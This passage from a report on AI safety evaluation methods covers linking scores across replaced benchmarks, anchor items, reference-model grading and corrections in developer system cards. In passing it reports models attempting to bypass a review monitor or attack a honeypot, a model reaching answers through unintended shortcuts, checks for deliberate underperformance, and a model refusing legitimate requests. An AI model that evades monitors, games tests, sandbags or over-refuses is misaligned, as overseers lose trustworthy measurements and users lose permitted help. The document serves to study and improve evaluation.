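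Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where severe failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations concern a dangerous subject, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of them and one in 100,000 of the rest. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about two failures, one from each group. If the evaluator instead takes half the sample from the dangerous subject, it will contain about 50 failures on that subject. The evaluator then weights each group by its true share of traffic, because the unweighted overall failure rate would be about 25 times too high.

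This method works only for dangers that the evaluator can identify in advance. The other half of the sample would probably contain at most one failure, so a severe failure in ordinary-looking conversations would still be very hard to detect. Auditor agents are better at finding such failures because they can keep changing a situation until the model fails.

### Passing findings from one method to another

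OpenAI turns its auditors' confirmed findings into fixed tests, which it uses to compare models and check whether a remedy works. With a fixed test, it can put the next model in the same situation, which it can't do with an auditor that changes its approach each time. Developers can then use resampling to find out whether the problem is common in real use.

Researchers can also check one method's results against another's. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking models even though it overstated how often they misbehave.

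## Keeping results comparable when a test is replaced

An evaluator who replaces a saturated test starts a new series of scores. If the last model on the old test passed 99% of items and the first model on the new test passes 60%, nobody can tell from these figures whether behaviour improved. To compare the two series, the evaluator has to run at least one model on both tests.

### Changing one thing at a time

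A revision often changes both the items and the grader. The invented scores below show how to separate the two changes.

| Version | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Old items, old grader | 98% | 99% |
| Old items, new grader | 94% | 97% |
| New items, new grader | 60% | 75% |

The middle row takes little extra work if the evaluator has saved the models' responses, because only the grading has to be redone. The new grader lowers Model B's score by 4 points, and the new items lower it by another 34. Without the middle row, the drop caused by the stricter grader would appear to come from harder items.

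When a test changes, older models need new scores to stay comparable with newer ones. OpenAI rescored older models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. In March 2026, it reported 63.3% for GPT-5.2 and 62.6% for GPT-5.4. In April, it switched to an updated implementation of the test and recalculated the older models' scores.

| Model | March card | April card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% |
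| GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not yet released | 58.4% |

GPT-5.5 scored 4.2 points lower than GPT-5.4 had in March, but 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.4 when both were tested on the same implementation. No single correction could have converted the old scores, because GPT-5.4's fell by 6.9 points and the other model's by 2.6. The grading may not explain all of GPT-5.4's drop, since its answers were also about 1,000 characters shorter on average in April. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models, which can change while keeping the same name, so GPT-5.4 itself may have changed.

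### Linking two scales

If the models' scores on the two tests fit the ability curve from the start of this report, the evaluator can convert one scale into the other. In the one-parameter version, every item has the same slope (a = 1), and the log-odds of passing an item are

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

where θ is the model's ability, or its tendency to behave well, and b is the item's difficulty. When two models take the same item, b cancels out of the difference between their log-odds. The gap between the models should therefore be the same on an easy test as on a hard one.

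Suppose two models score 95% and 98% on the old test. Their log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, a gap of 0.95. If the first model scores 40% on the new test, its log-odds there are −0.41. The second model should then have log-odds of −0.41 + 0.95 = 0.54, or a score of about 63%.

The first model's scores on the two tests show that the new test is 3.35 units harder, and the second model's score on the new test checks this link. If that score is far from the predicted 63%, the link has failed because of chance, the choice of items or the model itself. If the two tests may also have different slopes, the evaluator needs two models to set up the link and a third to check it. In the example, the second model should score 82% if the new test's slope is twice as steep as the old one's.

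A nearly saturated test can't be linked precisely to its replacement. If the old test had 1,000 items, the 95% interval for the log-odds gap between the models would run from 0.42 to 1.47. Even if the first model's 40% were exact, the interval for the predicted score would run from 50% to 74%. With 100 items, it would be unclear which model was better. If a model passes every item, its log-odds are infinite and the calculation fails. The most useful models for linking score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests, and these are usually older models.

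Average scores can also understate the gap between two models. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 old items are so easy that both models pass them all. On the other 100, the first model fails 50 and the second fails 20. The gap in log-odds is 1.39 on those 100 items, compared with 0.95 on the full test, and using the larger gap raises the predicted score on the new test from 63% to 73%. Evaluators should fit the curve to results on individual items whenever they have them.

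A conversion may also fail outside the range of results used to calculate it. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for answer length, using a formula based on models that wrote longer answers than its newest ones do. The formula raised the score of GPT-6 Sol, whose answers averaged 977 characters, from 47.1 to 53.2. OpenAI acknowledges that answers this short are outside the range used to set the formula.

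### Anchor items

When the older models are no longer available to run, anchor items, which appear unchanged in both versions, can link the two sets of results. Suppose last year's model passed 80% of the anchor items and this year's passes 90%. The odds of passing rose from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. If this year's model scores 40% on the new items, its odds of passing those are 0.67. Dividing by 2.25 gives 0.30, so last year's model would have scored about 23%.

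The anchor items have to cover a range of difficulty, since items that every model passes provide no link. The evaluator should also keep them secret, because if they leak into the training data, this year's model will pass more of them without behaving better elsewhere, and the link will exaggerate its progress. If scores suddenly jump on a few anchors while the rest barely move, the evaluator has reason to drop those few and recalculate. The anchors also shouldn't all be past failures of one model, because filter bias would then distort the link too.

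### When two tests measure different things

Linking assumes that a single trait determines the scores on both tests. This is doubtful for alignment, because a model can be good at refusing dangerous requests and bad at admitting its mistakes, or the reverse. The assumption can fail even within one kind of test. The table shows how often two OpenAI models refused to give unsafe help on the company's fixed set of jailbreaks.

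| Category | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Cyber | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-6 Sol is better than GPT-6 Luna at resisting biology attacks but worse at resisting cyber attacks, and both differences are too large to be due to chance. If the cyber prompts had been a replacement for the biology prompts, someone using Luna's scores on both tests and Sol's biology score would have predicted 94% for Sol on the new test, but Sol scored 79.8%.

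OpenAI's older Standard and Challenging sets show a similar problem. GPT-4o and o1-mini both scored 0.99 on the Standard set, so the link predicts equal scores on the Challenging set, but they scored 0.713 and 0.932. Either the Challenging set measured something else, or the Standard set was too close to saturation to show a difference that already existed.

Linked scores can also reflect a model's caution. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores for resisting jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Linking scores across two sets of harmful requests would count that tendency as progress.

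Evaluators can reduce the problem by linking each category separately and checking every link with a model they didn't use to make it. If the check fails, they should start a new series and say that it can't be joined to the old one.

### Epoch AI's common scale

The most ambitious attempt at linking concerns capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They used no anchor items. The links come from models that took several of the same benchmarks, and the researchers excluded any model with results on three or fewer. Their 1,324 scores fill only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The formula for each score is

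score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The fit depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would change nothing. Stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match would make no difference either. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

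A single number per model summarizes capability fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

The researchers think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly every model still had a low score. Near-perfect scores on a saturated alignment test likewise give little indication of how easy the test is.

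Alignment researchers would struggle to copy the method. It needs many models with results on several of the same tests, and developers usually run their internal alignment tests only on their own models. The method also uses average scores for whole benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence. A developer that published nine categories separately could therefore dominate the scale. Because many safety scores correlate with general capability, the fitted number might also be just another measure of capability.

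### Grading against reference models

AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, grades a model by comparing its rate of unacceptable responses with that of a reference system built from openly available models. A model is graded Poor if its rate is more than 3 times the reference's, Fair if it is 1.5 to 3 times, Good if it is 0.5 to 1.5 times, and Very Good if it is below 0.5 times. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses be unacceptable.

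A relative grade is easy to understand and gives some protection when the prompts change, since harder prompts also raise the reference models' failure rates. But the grade changes if better models replace the reference models. The table shows invented results for a model that always fails 2.4% of the time.

| Failure rate of the reference | Tested model's rate, relative to the reference | Grade |
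|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times | Good |
| 1% | 2.4 times | Fair |
| 0.5% | 4.8 times | Poor |

The model behaves the same in every row, but a reader who saw only the grades would think it had become much less safe. Raising the standard may be the right policy, because a failure rate that was normal two years ago may no longer be acceptable. A publisher that raises it should also give the failure rate beside the grade, and run the old and new references on the same prompts. If the new reference fails half as often as the old one on those prompts, a model that fails 1.2 times as often as the old reference fails 2.4 times as often as the new one.

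If the references stay the same, most new models will eventually earn one of the top two grades, and the grades will saturate. Grading by ratio also works poorly when the reference's failure rate is high or very low. On prompts so hard that the reference fails half of them, no model can fail more than twice as often, so none can be graded Poor. If the reference fails only 12 of 12,000 prompts, its true failure rate could be from about half to 1.7 times the measured one, and the boundaries between grades become equally uncertain.

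Anyone with a copy of the weights can run an openly available reference model unchanged years later, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model that it serves only over the internet.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI has published more of its replacements than most developers, so its system cards show how well the links hold up in practice.

| Test | What OpenAI did in 2026 | Link to earlier results |
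|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, a set of known jailbreaks | Replaced it in March with attacks that adapt over several turns | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also took the new test |
| Connectors, and Search and Function-Calling (prompt injection) | Had dropped both as saturated by September | The replacement dates from the GPT-5.6 release |
| Anti-Scheming and Memory (monitoring of reasoning) | Suspended both after the GPT-5.4 results | None until improved versions exist |
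| Five alignment tests, including the honeypot | Revised them slightly on 22 September | GPT-6 Astra and older models took the revised tests |

When OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test, it also ran two older models on the new one, so their results can be compared with GPT-5.4's. The new test shows a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The card gives no score for GPT-5.4 on the old test, StrongReject, so that series stops before GPT-5.4.

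Saturation was only part of the reason to retire the prompt-injection tests. OpenAI had warned in March that both used examples from the same data as its training, so they could not measure how a model would handle new attacks. A reader told only that recent models saturated the tests might conclude that the models had solved prompt injection. The replacement is becoming saturated too, since Astra already scores 99.99% on the part that covers direct attacks.

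The two suspended tests are a harder case, because OpenAI suspended them after a new model had done badly on them, and a grading problem that raised a new model's score might never have been noticed. OpenAI's reasons are still plausible. On Anti-Scheming, the monitor checked for anything suspicious in the model's reasoning, while the grader checked for one particular kind of misconduct, so the two often disagreed for reasons unrelated to how openly the model reasoned. Memory was the hint test with the grading problem described earlier.

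Dropping tests with low scores also raises a model's average. Suppose a model averages 70% over 13 tests and scores 40% on two of them. Without those two, its average rises to about 75%, even though the model hasn't changed. When OpenAI reported in April that GPT-5.5 was about as easy to monitor as earlier models, it no longer used two of its earlier tests. Such a comparison is fair only if every model's average leaves out the same tests.

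OpenAI handled the September revision better, running the revised tests on Astra and the GPT-5.6 models as well as on the two new models. Astra's results do little to link the old and new versions, because it made no attempt to bypass the Auto-Review monitor or attack the honeypot in either. The link comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3% on Auto-Review and from 55.4% to 59.6% on the honeypot. The revised tests are therefore probably slightly harder, although chance could explain some of the difference.

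GPT-5.6 Sol is also a common baseline for the two simulations of coding work inside OpenAI. It received serious flags on 0.135% of the 54,218 tasks used to test Astra and 0.131% of the 50,319 used to test GPT-6 Sol. The two sets were therefore about equally difficult for it, so Astra's 0.063% can reasonably be compared with GPT-6 Sol's 0.083%.

The September results cannot be compared directly with those from April, when OpenAI reported serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.5 on 0.01% of tasks. Astra's reported rate was six times as high, but OpenAI had since expanded the monitor's list from 6 categories of misbehaviour to 11, and the tasks were different too. Running GPT-5.5 on a few thousand of the September tasks would not be enough, because at a rate of 0.01% it would probably receive no serious flags. OpenAI would have to run it on the full set, or have the new monitor read the transcripts saved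 in April.

### Keeping a record of corrections

Corrections to scores need the same care as new versions of a test. According to the dated change log in Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, but the entry does not give the old scores. The change log for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more useful because it gives both the old and new scores. Anthropic lists the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, as corrected from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better method of detecting cheating found nine more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way.

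Anthropic marked those nine answers as wrong instead of running the test again. This is quick, but it probably makes the corrected score slightly too low, because the model might have solved some of the nine problems honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup. Comparing one model's score from the improved detector with another's from the old one favours the model checked with the old detector.

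### When failing a test was evidence of safety

Some tests are most useful while models still fail them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, and a model that failed an easier version of a dangerous task could hardly manage the real one. Anthropic could therefore use these failures to rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4).

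Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than failing is that it lacks one. Suppose a model able to automate AI research would pass a test 99% of the time. If models without this ability pass only 10% of the time, they are 90 times as likely to fail as a model that has it. Once models without the ability pass 95% of the time, a pass is almost equally likely from either kind. A new model's pass then doesn't show that it is dangerous, but the test can no longer rule that out.

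In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research, which "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in lifearchitect, *The Memo*, 2026). According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on LessWrong, the model used an experimental setup to achieve a 427-fold speedup on one task, where the threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

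The decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, who estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. People who use a model every day know things about it that no benchmark measures. But the sample was small, the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and the wide range of estimates suggests that they were not all measuring the same thing. Anthropic could have made the survey easier to interpret by asking the same people to rate the previous model at the same time, so that the two models could be compared.

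Reactions differed on how much this mattered. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the release but thought the system behind it had broken down, and added that every other developer's was worse.

A failure is evidence of inability only if the model tried. To look for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases but acknowledged that the method could easily miss subtle ones. thezvi suggests comparing results on dangerous tasks with results on related harmless ones, which is another use for linking. If a model is expected to score 70% on a dangerous biology test, based on its ordinary biology scores, but scores 40%, the evaluator should find out why.

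Anthropic has since relied on several kinds of evidence in place of the failed tests. In a separate report on sabotage risk, which came out on 10 February according to the card's change log, it assessed what Opus 4.6 could do with its access to the company's systems. It also publishes broader Risk Reports, which it expects to update every three to six months.

Anthropic has compared later models with ones it had already assessed. In May, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. It reported that Claude Opus 5's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. It also said Opus 5 was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research.

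Comparisons with an earlier model have the same weakness as grades based on reference models. If each of five successive models is 10% more capable than the last, and evaluators judge each one comparable to its predecessor, the fifth is 61% more capable than the model they originally assessed. Also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline would reveal the accumulated increase. Measuring the pace of research avoids saturation, but a company may notice an acceleration only after it has begun.

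Harder tests can still rule out some capabilities. In biology, OpenAI uses one set of tests for its High risk level and a harder set for Critical. GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6% on a High test of troubleshooting virus experiments, above the 31% threshold, but stayed below the threshold on every Critical test. On one Critical test, about a virus's protein shell, it scored 0.534 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI did not run the Critical tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test.

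### A reporting checklist

An evaluator who changes a test should publish:

- the version and date of the test, and the reason for the change, such as saturation, a faulty grader, leaked items or a new policy
- the number of items added, removed and kept, and any change to the grader, the scoring rule or the number of runs
- the exact version and reasoning setting of every model tested
- scores on both versions for at least two models, or three if the slopes may differ, preferably models that score well away from the limits
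- scores for the same models on the old items under the new grader
- results on the anchor items, separately from the rest
- the number of failures and the number of trials behind each percentage
- the models whose failures helped to select the new items
- the old and new values of every corrected score, and which other models the evaluator rechecked
- the last results of every suspended test, and what has to change before it returns
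- for a test that rules out a dangerous capability, the threshold and the evidence that will replace the test once a model passes it
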